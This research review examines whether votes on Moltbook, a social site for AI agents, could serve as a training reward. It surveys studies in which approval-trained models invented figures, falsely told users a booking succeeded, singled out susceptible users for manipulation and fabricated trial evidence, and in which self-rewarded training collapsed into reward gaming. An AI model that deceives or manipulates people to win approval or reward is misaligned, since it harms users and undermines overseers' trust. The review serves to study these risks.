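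The site resembles Reddit or Twitter in several ways. A few posts attract huge discussions while most attract little, and interest fades at a similar rate. A ten-hour-old post gets new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. These patterns held across monthly samples from February to August.

Copying can produce very uneven popularity without any judgement of quality, so votes and comments are not evidence that agents judge posts as people do. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied a second site, a small public wiki that thousands of agents used in June 2026 to help one another pass a timed test. A model with one adjustable number, in which agents copy whatever the site shows them, reproduced the uneven distribution of agents across pages.

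Upvotes on Moltbook differ from those on human sites. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, average upvotes grow in proportion to $n^{0.79}$, where $n$ is the number of comments, so posts with ten times as many comments average only about six times as many upvotes.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia tested and rejected four explanations for this gap. Downvotes were too rare to matter, at 0.31 percent of votes. Upvotes did not stop arriving much sooner than comments, since after one day posts had 99.4 percent of their three-day upvotes and 98.3 percent of their three-day comments. Argumentative threads did not fall further behind in votes than agreeable ones. The exponent stayed below 1 at every level of author karma, although it was lowest (0.67) for authors with the most karma.

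The missing checklist step cannot explain the exponent either. As De Marzo, Marin and Garcia point out, if agents were equally reluctant to vote everywhere, every post would have fewer votes but the exponent would still be 1. Something must make votes scarcer relative to comments in large discussions, and nobody has identified it. Until someone does, a developer should treat votes and comments as separate rewards. Adding them would favour the largest threads, which have the least approval relative to their activity.

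### Who is behind the accounts

A vote or post on Moltbook may come from an agent acting on its own, an agent following its owner's request, or a script. Li tried to distinguish the first two by the timing of posts. An agent that posts on a schedule should leave regular gaps between posts, but prompts from a person at odd moments should make the gaps uneven. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average, and counted accounts below 0.5 as probably autonomous and those above 1.0 as probably human-prompted.

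Of 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5 percent fell into the autonomous group, 36.8 percent into the human-prompted group and the rest in between. Li also traced six ideas that had made the site famous, including a lobster-themed religion and manifestos against humanity. None began with a clearly autonomous account. Three came from accounts with irregular timing, one from an account in the middle range, and two from accounts with too few posts to classify.

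The method probably undercounts autonomous agents, because an agent may wake up on schedule but decide on each visit whether to post. If it posts with probability $p$ on each visit, independently of earlier visits, the coefficient of variation of the intervals between its posts is $\sqrt{1-p}$. An agent that posts on one visit in ten would score 0.95, just below the human-prompted range. An agent would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits to be classified as autonomous.

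Li's strongest evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown at the start of February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. But if the measured gaps include the shutdown, the shutdown itself produces part of this result. An agent with ten gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours scores about 1.5, even if no person ever interfered with its schedule.

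Irregular timing can also come from scripts. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts that were still posting near the end of their data, and 99 had irregular timing. Many acted in bursts too fast for a person to type, and one produced 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 12 milliseconds. The timing method therefore provides reasonable evidence that the early site was not purely autonomous, but it is a poor way to decide which individual posts to keep.

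Evidence of coordinated commenting is stronger. Li found four accounts that wrote 32 percent of all comments, almost all of them on February 5. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The problem continued after the launch. From eight months of data, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia excluded about 34,000 posts that a few accounts had flooded with repetitive comments. These posts were 0.8 percent of the total but held about half of all the comments collected.

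Researchers disagree about how many people own the agents. Wiz's figure of about 17,000 owners covers all registered agents, most of which never posted. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 106,916 X (formerly Twitter) accounts linked to agent profiles, almost all with exactly one agent. Their conclusion that there were no bot farms doesn't follow, because one person can open many X accounts, and 71.1 percent of these had neither a picture nor a description.

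Coordinated voting is harder to establish because these studies had vote totals but no record of who cast each vote. Li found 118 identical posts offering "Karma for Karma", an attempt to trade votes, but the posts don't prove that anyone accepted.

Some karma totals are too high to have come from ordinary voting on posts. The account with the most karma in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had 235,000 points and four posts. No post in that dataset had more than 7,858 upvotes, so four posts could explain at most about 31,000 of those points. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports karma scores of up to 14.6 million, more than the 13.5 million votes that De Marzo, Marin and Garcia counted across more than four million posts.

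Scores like these may explain why two studies disagree about karma. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers and treats karma as a sign of trust, while Zerhoudi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.001. A few accounts with enormous karma and few followers can bring an ordinary correlation close to zero. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia compared ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values, and found that authors with more karma tended to get more upvotes per post (a correlation of 0.48).

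### Do agents respond to votes?

If agents change their behaviour to win votes, the signal will drift between training rounds even though no model's weights have changed. Two studies from February reached opposite conclusions about this.

Feng and colleagues combined ten public datasets covering about 148,000 agents from January 27 to February 28. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. Among agents with more than five karma points, this share fell from about 60 percent for those with the most karma to about 35 percent for those with the least. They conclude that upvotes make agents, especially popular ones, post more.

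Most of that pattern would appear even if agents ignored their votes. Suppose an agent writes $n$ posts and each is equally likely to be the most upvoted. On average, the share of its posts that come after the top one is $(n-1)/2n$, which is 33 percent for three posts, 45 percent for ten and almost 50 percent for a hundred. Agents with little karma tend to have few posts, so their share should be lower by chance alone. The rest of the pattern, from 50 to 60 percent, could arise because upvotes per post were much higher in the first days. An agent that joined early would tend to get its top post early and write most of its posts afterward.

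For the second result in *MoltNet*, Feng and colleagues measured how similar agents' posts were to their written personas, using 9,214 agents with a persona and at least three posts. After an agent's most upvoted post, similarity fell for 71 percent of agents, and the average dropped from 0.345 to 0.256.

The analysis had no comparison group, and agents' similarity to their personas was falling regardless of votes. Among agents active for at least a week, it declined from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. The month also included February 9, when 96 percent of new posts were token-minting messages, which are unrelated to most personas. If an agent started posting these messages after its top post, the upvotes would appear to have caused its drift.

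Regression to the mean is another problem. A post usually ranks first partly because of luck or favourable circumstances, and these tend to fade whether or not the agent reacts. Feng and colleagues left the top post out of both averages, which removes the luck specific to that post but not the effect of the circumstances around it.

Agents' posts also had little connection to their personas from the start, so votes could not have eroded much alignment. Only 5.8 percent of posts were closer to their author's persona than 95 percent of random pairings were, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance.

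Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, used a better control. They divided each agent's history into consecutive blocks of, for example, ten posts, and asked whether the next block moved toward the posts that had done well in the current one. Each post becomes a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and $c$ is the average of such lists for a group of posts. With $d$ as the distance between two averages, the measure is

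$$\big[d(c_{\text{next}}, c_{\text{low}}) - d(c_{\text{now}}, c_{\text{low}})\big] - \big[d(c_{\text{next}}, c_{\text{top}}) - d(c_{\text{now}}, c_{\text{top}})\big]$$

where "top" and "low" are the 30 percent of posts in the current block with the highest and lowest scores. The result is positive if the agent moves toward its successful posts and away from its unsuccessful ones. Li, Li and Zhou then shuffled the scores within each block and repeated the calculation. Shuffling leaves the text and its timing alone, so a general trend on the site would affect the real and shuffled results equally. The two sets of results almost coincided, both centred on zero, and the same happened when they compared wording instead of meaning.

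This is good evidence against a large shift in content, but the test could miss a small one because each group contains only three posts from a block of ten. Many posts also had no votes, so the split between top and low must often have been arbitrary. The test does not cover how often agents post, so *MoltNet*'s claim about posting volume could still be true, though the evidence for it is poor.

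Agents may also have had little chance to respond to feedback, because until about March 1 the heartbeat checklist did not include looking at reactions to their own posts. Both studies used data from before that change, so they provide little evidence about agents that now check those reactions first on every visit. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), a dataset paper, nevertheless lists a shift toward upvoted content among the site's known behaviours.

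A developer who uses upvotes as a training reward changes the model directly, even if the agents on the site ignore their votes. Agents' indifference might make the data from a single harvest cleaner, because fewer posts would be attempts to please voters.

### Do agents have predictable preferences?

A reward model needs voters whose tastes it can learn. In June, Li, Han and Zhang (2026) tested a closely related question in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, which was whether recommendation methods could predict which new communities each agent would join. They used data from January 27 to March 30 and kept the roughly 80,000 agents with at least five posts or comments. They trained nine methods on the first nine weeks and tested the predictions on the tenth.

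A list of the most popular communities predicted which ones agents would join about as well as any other method. For 4.4 percent of agents, its ten suggestions included a community the agent later joined. The best conventional method, which recommends communities that share members with those the agent already uses, reached 4.5 percent. Methods designed to learn each agent's tastes did worse, and more data did not help them. For agents with at least 100 posts or comments, the main method of this kind did worst of all. Adding the agents' descriptions of themselves made no consistent improvement.

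Agents are somewhat predictable as a population but hardly at all as individuals. Li, Han and Zhang suggest that many agents share the same models and that their configuration files rarely specify what they should like, but they had no data on either. Predictions about people usually get worse when there is a gap between training and testing, but theirs did not with gaps of up to four weeks, so whatever draws agents to communities was fairly constant over that time.

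The test may understate individual preferences because it left out communities that an agent already used. In *MoltNet*, 85.6 percent of agents took part in only one community. Staying there could reflect a strong preference or just a default setting, and a test limited to new communities can't distinguish the two. The test also predicted posts and comments rather than votes, and agents might be more selective when they vote.

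When Li, Han and Zhang weighted past activity by the karma it had earned, they could better predict which communities agents would go to next. The success rate rose from 4.4 to 9.4 percent for the popularity list and from 4.5 to 10.1 percent for the best method. Votes therefore contain information that raw activity does not, which is evidence against the claim that they carry no signal. But agents may go to those communities because the site makes them prominent.

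### How much of the vote could be a stable signal

The closest thing to an estimate comes from regressions by De Marzo, Marin and Garcia on posts with at least one comment and one upvote. The author's standing, measured by karma and follower counts, explained 25 percent of the variation in upvotes (on a logarithmic scale). The number of comments explained 16 percent, and the two together explained 41 percent. Features of the comments' text, such as how many expressed agreement or asked a question, added less than one percentage point to what the number of comments explained.

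That leaves 59 percent for the quality of the post, its place in the feed, the time of day and chance, in unknown proportions. Quality may also account for some of the 25 percent, since good authors should accumulate karma. These figures therefore put no useful upper or lower limit on the share of votes that reflects quality.

A developer also can't read the regression results as Hardt's $\alpha$ and $\beta$, because the regressions compare posts at one stage of the site's history and can't show which effects would persist if the model changed. The effects of the site's suggestions, its default communities and the voters' taste for philosophy might all persist, and would then count as stable signal along with any real quality.

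The typical post in those regressions had about four upvotes, so vote counts would be noisy even if every vote were independent and depended only on quality. If one post deserved an average of five votes and another four, the worse post would still get more votes in about three comparisons out of ten. A developer could reduce this noise by keeping only posts with many votes, but visibility and copying probably matter most for those posts.

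Researchers could measure how much earlier votes influence later ones by giving randomly chosen posts an extra upvote and counting how many more follow. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment of this kind on a human site, where one such vote made further upvotes 32 percent more likely.

The other approach is to compare votes on similar posts before and after many owners switch to a new model. De Marzo's public archive of Moltbook covers eight months and continues to grow, but it doesn't identify the model behind each agent. Only 1.5 percent of agents in *Form Without Function* named a model in their profiles. Of those, 89 percent named Claude, so even a large group of voters may have little variety. Meta presumably has a record of who cast each vote, but it may not know which model was used, because owners choose the model on their own computers.

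## Experiments with audience approval as the reward

Moltbook's records cannot show how training on its votes would change a model. Researchers can study this kind of training in controlled experiments, where they choose the voters and compare the model before and after training. In one of the experiments closest to Moltbook's situation, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open-weight models to win the approval of an audience consisting only of language models. Approval rose, and in most cases so did some form of deception or inflammatory language, though less uniformly than the paper's abstract suggests.

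### Pitches, speeches and posts

The two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each learned three tasks. In the sales task they wrote pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, and in the election task they wrote short campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress. In the social media task they turned news articles into posts meant to attract likes. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

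GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, each with a short biography (one was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*). Each character read two messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose between them.

The first training method was rejection fine-tuning. The model wrote two messages for each item, and El and Zou trained it on the one that most characters preferred, together with the reasoning behind it. This amounts to one round of curation by a panel, which amplifies mild preferences. If each of 20 independent voters preferred style A to style B 60 percent of the time, the majority would pick A in about 81 percent of pairs containing one message in each style (splitting ties evenly). If the model initially used each style half the time, one round would raise A's share to 66 percent, compared with 55 percent for a single voter.

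The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what all 20 characters had written about the two messages. The replies under a post on an agent site could be used in the same way.

After training, each model competed against its untrained version for the audience's choice, so 50 percent would mean no improvement. With text feedback, Qwen won 57.5 percent of the social media contests, 53.0 percent of the elections and 50.5 percent of the sales. Llama won 52.4, 54.9 and 55.9 percent, in the same order. Rejection fine-tuning gave slightly smaller gains on average.

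### What else increased

GPT-4o then judged the test messages for five kinds of problem. The table gives the percentage of messages that had each one.

| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Invented figures (elections) | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
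| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist language (elections) | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Invented figures (social media) | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

El and Zou call invented figures "disinformation". The judge looked for any number missing from the source, such as a death toll of 80 in a post about a bombing when the article said at least 78. Populist language includes phrases such as "the system is broken", which may be true.

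The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. In both cases, the gain and the harms come from different runs. Llama made the sales gain with rejection fine-tuning, but its rise in deception came with text feedback. Llama also made the vote gain, but the election harms came from a Qwen run that gained only 2.4 points. The social media numbers do come from a single run, in which Qwen with text feedback gained 7.5 points of engagement while its invented figures rose by 188.6 percent.

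Many of these percentages are also increases on very small counts. The 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing means about 27 pitches in 1,024 instead of 23, which could easily be chance. The number of social media posts in which Qwen invented figures rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance. El and Zou report error ranges, but these come from running the judge three times, so they leave out the variation between training runs.

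Llama's social media posts are an exception. They became more popular while their invented figures fell by more than a quarter, so an audience can reward something other than deception even when nothing stops the model from deceiving.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with a second audience, for which GPT-4o-mini simulated each person from only an age, sex, education level, income and type of area. The gains in approval were about as large as with the first audience, or larger. Misrepresentation and populist language rose again for both models and both methods, but the other problems fell about as often as they rose. Problems increased in 13 of 20 comparisons, against 18 of 20 with the first audience. GPT-4o-mini simulated both audiences, so changing the persona text was enough to change which harms training produced. A developer who tested a reward on one group of agents would therefore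 have limited grounds for trusting it with another.

The experiment lacks a control model trained on randomly chosen messages, which would show how much of the change came from the audience's choices and how much from training on the model's own output. Training on a model's own output can have a large effect, at least with a different training method. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026), a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters at first responded safely to all 20 harmful requests. A simulated user praised its replies. In each round, the model learned to respond without the praise as it would have responded after reading it.

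Nobody rewarded compliance, and the simulated user had instructions to accept refusals, but the model's compliance with other harmful requests rose from 31 percent to as much as 64 percent. It reached 97 percent when the single word "Excellent" replaced the praise. These figures are peaks, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues report the most harmful point they found during training. Even so, a random-choice control seems necessary for any experiment in which a model trains on its own posts.

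El and Zou also tested one of their models, Llama, on people by showing 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one written before training and one after training with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's version 56.2 percent of the time, almost exactly the simulated rate of 55.9 percent. El and Zou treated all 925 choices as independent in their significance test, although the choices concern only 49 products. The agreement is still good evidence that Llama learned more than a quirk of GPT-4o-mini, but it does not show that people would have rewarded the deceptive pitches in particular.

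### Instructions to be truthful

All of these increases occurred even though the prompts told the models to be accurate. The sales prompt asked for a pitch that stayed true to the product description, and the other two asked the model to stay faithful to the biography or the facts. El and Zou conclude that such safeguards are fragile. But every run included an accuracy instruction, so the results can't show how much worse the models would have been without one.

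The audience also could not enforce the instruction, because it chose between two messages without seeing the source. One trained model wrote that a watch case had "soft and flexible silicone material", which the product description never mentioned. A reader with only the pitch would see that as a helpful detail. Voters on an agent site also can't see the source when a post describes something that happened elsewhere.

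A later experiment, reported in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), did compare training with and without guidance. It used records of historical criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A small Qwen3 model acted as the prosecutor and had to argue from a fixed list of evidence, which made fabrications easier to identify. A larger model, Qwen3.5, acted as the juror and stated its probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was the total increase in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

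After 100 training steps, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor moved a juror who started at 10 percent up by an average of 0.86, compared with 0.49 before training. It also went from making about one invented claim per trial to more than six. The habit of inventing claims carried over to two tasks outside the training, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice.

A prompt that defined the acceptable and unacceptable tactics reduced use of the unacceptable ones by 6 to 14 percent before training, but the advantage faded as training went on. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes correctly identified a tactic as prohibited, then immediately used it in the argument. The reward didn't distinguish honest tactics from dishonest ones. Honest tactics such as appeals to logic were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, so the prosecutor didn't have to lie to do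 well.

Some of the inventions may have been mistakes. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether an invented claim was true according to the evidence, models that had trained for longer were more likely to accept it. The results call for some caution because the same Qwen3.5 model was both the juror and the auditor that counted the inventions.

### Learning which users to manipulate

Pan and colleagues (2024) found that when a model kept revising its posts for engagement, it became more toxic without any training, an effect known as in-context reward hacking. On an agent site, a memory file that records which posts did well could have the same effect between harvests.

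In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct act as an assistant to simulated users, who gave it a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers retrained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle several times.

In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. The trained assistant often said that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about the booking but tried more often to talk users out of the trip. In other settings, it learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage drug use or theft if the user seemed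 to want that.

In the most important experiment, only some users rewarded such encouragement. Williams and colleagues described these users as gullible or dependent on the assistant, and the others as independent. Even when just 2 percent of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to recognize them and encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. It still did so when the descriptions no longer called these users gullible.

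Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. A sycophancy test before release, which OpenAI did not have for its GPT-4o update, could therefore miss behaviour that appears only with certain users.

The researchers wrote these users to like bad advice, so the experiment is weak evidence of how common such users are. It is good evidence that a model can learn to exploit a small group of users, because random variation in its answers was enough for it to find them. Williams and colleagues note that a model normally has no information about the paid annotators who rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most of them share. On an agent site, a voter's profile and past posts are public, so a model could adapt to individual voters much as it did to these users.

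Clark's proposal for Moltbook involved long-horizon rewards, which in theory increase a model's incentive to manipulate. Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour rose no more than it had with one or two steps. They suspect that their training method was too weak. If so, longer conversations may lead to more harmful behaviour as methods improve.

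### What models like to read

An audience of models can also prefer different texts than a human audience would. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected 109 product descriptions, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film summaries, all written by people. Five language models each wrote their own versions. For each item, the same five models then read a human text and a model's text, in both orders, and chose which product, paper or film to recommend.

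For products, the models chose GPT-4's text over the human-written text 89 percent of the time, while human raters chose it only 36 percent of the time. The gap was smaller for abstracts (78 against 61 percent) and films (70 against 58 percent). With text from the older GPT-3.5, the models and the raters agreed about films. The human figures are rough because there were only 13 raters, all research assistants, but that can't explain a gap as wide as the one for products.

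The order of the texts also mattered. In one comparison, GPT-4 picked the first film summary 73 percent of the time. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders to account for this, but a forum feed presents posts in a single order.

The preference seems to be for model-written text in general. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the same data to test whether each model gave its own writing extra support, after allowing for each writer's appeal to all the models and each chooser's overall preference for model text. The extra support was 1.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. The test would almost certainly have detected an effect of five points. Żatuchin declares a competing interest (running a company that measures how AI systems describe brands), but the data are public.

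Other studies do find favouritism within a model family, usually on a smaller scale. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families compared answers, and no model judged its own. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other judges. Using human judgements to control for quality did not reduce the effect.

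Much of the judges' favouritism toward their own family's answers seems to come from familiarity. On average, a judge assigned each piece of text in its own family's answers about twice the probability it assigned to text in other families' answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured favouritism by 61 percent. Awuni and colleagues caution that this is a statistical association and does not prove that familiarity is the cause.

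The evidence is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models judging medical answers ranked their own family's answers an average of 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than other judges did. That average includes each judge's own answers, so it may partly measure favouritism toward its own work. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared model judges with human raters and found no significant favouritism toward any of three families. Żatuchin cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues in which eight of 20 judges favoured their own answers and nine were biased against them.

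For an agent site, a preference that all models share matters more than a model's preference for its own family. A developer could reduce the family preference by counting votes from several companies' models, but the shared preference would remain. Giving the voters different personas may not help much either. El and Zou's 20 characters all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so they would have shared many of its preferences.

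Suppose a model writes half of its product descriptions in GPT-4's style and half in the style of human sellers. A developer fits a reward model to votes on the descriptions and uses it to train the model with a drift penalty of 0.5. If the voters have the preferences that Laurito and colleagues measured in language models, the trained model writes in GPT-4's style 98 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent if they have the human raters' preferences. Training shifts the model's style in opposite directions for the two audiences, but the developer would see approval rise in both cases.

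People may also know things about the subject that aren't in the text. El and Zou suggest that real users could recognize and penalize invented claims, which might reduce the harm from training on their feedback. They also note that in a market where AI agents do the buying, a simulated audience is an accurate copy of the real one. The same holds for an agent site, where success with a simulated audience could carry over directly to the real one.

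### When the voters and the trainee share a base model

Familiarity becomes especially awkward as a reward when the voters run the model that the developer is about to train. Suppose they judge a text $y$ by its quality $q(y)$ plus a bonus for how probable their own model finds it, $c \log \pi_v(y)$, where $\pi_v$ is the voters' model and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. With a drift penalty of weight 1, training takes the starting model $\pi_0$ to a new one proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{q(y)}\,\pi_v(y)^c$. If the voters run the starting model, then $\pi_v = \pi_0$ and

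$$\pi_1(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)^{1+c}\, e^{q(y)}$$

The bonus rewards the model for whatever it was already likely to write. If the starting model uses phrasing A 60 percent of the time and phrasing B, of equal length and quality, 40 percent of the time, one round with $c = 0.2$ raises A to 62 percent. The bonus can also override a small difference in quality, so the model still moves toward A if the voters would otherwise prefer B by 51 to 49.

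Voters from an unrelated family would reward their own model's habits instead. If that model used B 60 percent of the time, its votes would push the trainee away from A. Mixing voters from different families could therefore cancel some of the effect, but only for habits that differ between families.

Two of the experiments used the same model as trainee and audience, but neither isolates this effect. Williams and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the assistant and most of the users, but they told the users what to like. El and Zou trained GPT-4o-mini on sales and social media for an audience that GPT-4o-mini also simulated. They could not train it on elections because OpenAI's system rejected the data as unsafe. With rejection fine-tuning and the first audience, GPT-4o-mini won 58.1 percent of the sales contests, more than either of the other models, but 51.7 percent of the social media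 contests, fewer than either.

Text feedback did worse than rejection fine-tuning in three of the four tests with GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because a model has little to learn from comments it could have written itself. El and Zou did not report how often the trained GPT-4o-mini deceived anyone, so they leave open whether a shared base model makes the harms worse.

In all of these experiments, the audience stayed the same while the model it judged was trained. El and Zou ran one round of training. Williams and colleagues ran several, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran many, but both kept the same simulated users throughout. On an agent site, voters that switched to the newly trained model would share the habits they were judging.

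The formula gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose each round of training starts from the latest model. If the voters keep running the original model, the exponent on $\pi_0$ increases by $c$ each round and reaches $1 + ct$ after $t$ rounds. If they always switch to the latest model, the exponent is multiplied by $1 + c$ each round and reaches $(1+c)^t$. In the example with two equally good phrasings, A's share after 10 rounds is 77 percent with the original voters and 92 percent with voters who switch. After 20 rounds, it is 88 percent with the original voters and nearly 100 percent with voters who switch.

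A small laboratory could test this. El and Zou's full set of experiments took about 75 GPU-hours, plus the cost of the OpenAI models. A second round could use the trained Llama and Qwen models as the audience and compare the results with those from an unchanged audience.

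## Experiments with self-checked problem solving as the reward

Most of the checks available on a forum come from models similar to the one in training. This may weaken Clark's other filter, "provable real world problem solving", which otherwise looks safer than an audience's approval because approval is poor evidence that a post is true.

### Checks in order of independence

Suppose a post asks for a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and an agent submits one that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4. That function gets 1900 and 2100 wrong, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. Here are four ways to check the function, starting with the one that depends least on the agent.

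1. **Formal proof or hidden tests.** A proof checker would reject any supposed proof that the function follows the full calendar rule. Hidden tests would catch the error if they included a year like 1900.
2. **Tests written by the solver.** A computer really runs these tests, but an agent that believes the shortcut will expect the wrong answer for 1900, or won't think of testing it.
3. **Confirmation by other agents.** Some readers may know the rule for century years, but readers that run on the same model may all have the same gap.
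4. **Agreement among the model's own answers.** The model solves the problem many times and treats its most common answer as correct.

### A program that inspects the database

Agents do much of their work for their owners on websites, where success is harder to check than in mathematics. Developers often ask another model to judge the result. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, replaced that judge with a program. They gave GPT-5.2 screenshots of a real website and had it write a working copy with its own database, try the copy in a browser and fix the bugs. They made 149 copies. On average, each copy and its roughly 50 tasks cost $3.60 and took 83.5 minutes to make.

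In one task, the agent must sort apartments in Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the name and price of the cheapest. A program queries the database directly, finds that the answer is Reed-Hill Apartments, and checks whether the agent's answer includes that name. The agent has no access to the program or the database.

Chae and colleagues had two small models attempt the tasks on 97 of the sites, then fine-tuned each model on its own successful attempts. They tested both on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on websites outside the training set. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 7.9 to 13.9 percent (10 more tasks) and Llama-3.2-3B's from 3.0 to 12.7 percent (16 more tasks). The models also improved on live websites, although a model judged those results.

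In another test, the researchers trained agents repeatedly on copies of single websites. These agents improved more than agents trained with an earlier method that uses a model as the judge. The earlier method also used different tasks and the original sites, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the advantage came from the check.

Four graduate students reviewed a small sample of tasks and found that the checking program was correct about success or failure only 76 percent of the time. Most errors arose because resetting a site filled its database with new random contents, while the check was still written for the old ones. Chae and colleagues report that rerunning the validation program finds and fixes such errors. But a fixed rule can be consistently wrong, and because GPT-5.2 wrote the site, the task and the check, one misunderstanding could affect all three.

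### What a passing check leaves out

Even a correct check covers only the requirements that someone thought to test. The leap-year shortcut is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so it would pass a test of ten random years 93 percent of the time. If the apartment check required only that the answer include the right name, an agent could pass by listing every apartment in the city.

Some of the missing requirements concern safety. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) quotes a popular Moltbook post that described a scan of 286 skills (packages of instructions and code that agents can install). According to the post, one was a credential stealer disguised as a weather tool. A test that checked only whether the tool reported the weather would probably have passed it.

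The community also chooses which problems to post, and checking the answers cannot correct that choice. If agents mostly post about their own memory files, a developer who rewards correct solutions will get a model that is good at managing memory files. Votes can narrow the range of problems further, just as repeated selection made a mildly preferred style take over.

Difficulty also matters, because common reinforcement learning methods compare several attempts at the same problem, and a model learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, therefore kept only problems that a model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. Agents' posts about finished jobs mostly describe problems that a current model can already solve. Even a correct answer may pass on other traits of the model that wrote it.

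### Majority vote as the reward

Where no external check exists, a developer can let the model grade itself. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), did this with the following procedure:

1. Sample 64 answers to a question without giving the model the correct one.
2. Extract the final answer $a_i$ from each and find the most common, $\hat a$.
3. Give each answer the reward $r_i = 1$ if $a_i = \hat a$, and $r_i = 0$ otherwise.
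4. Use 32 of the answers to adjust the model's weights so that rewarded answers become more likely, then repeat with the updated model.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent after the model trained on those problems without their answers. Across several benchmarks, the trained model's average attempt was more accurate than the original model's majority vote, which one might have expected to be a ceiling. Training did not help on every test, and the same model's accuracy on a science test fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent.

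At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37 percent of the problems, but 92 percent of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that when the majority answer is wrong, other wrong answers usually differ from it and so correctly get a 0. The 92 percent is less impressive given that the untrained model was right about 13 percent of the time, so giving every answer a 0 would have been correct about 87 percent of the time. When the majority is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer.

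Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same reward for longer runs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on other competition problems. With two of the collections, it did about as well as a model trained on the correct answers. With the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply.

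By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. The reward can't penalize this, because identical answers always agree. The measured reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed, so a developer who monitored only agreement would have thought training was going unusually well.

Later work suggests this is a general problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared majority voting with rewards based on a model's confidence. Every internal reward tested produced early gains and then a decline. When the decline began depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its accuracy, and less on engineering choices. Training on small sets of problems avoided the decline.

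In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only models specialized in mathematics benefited from majority voting. A general Qwen model improved at science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. Zuo and colleagues had found gains for Llama models too, but they mostly tested models on the same problems they had trained them on, which may explain the difference.

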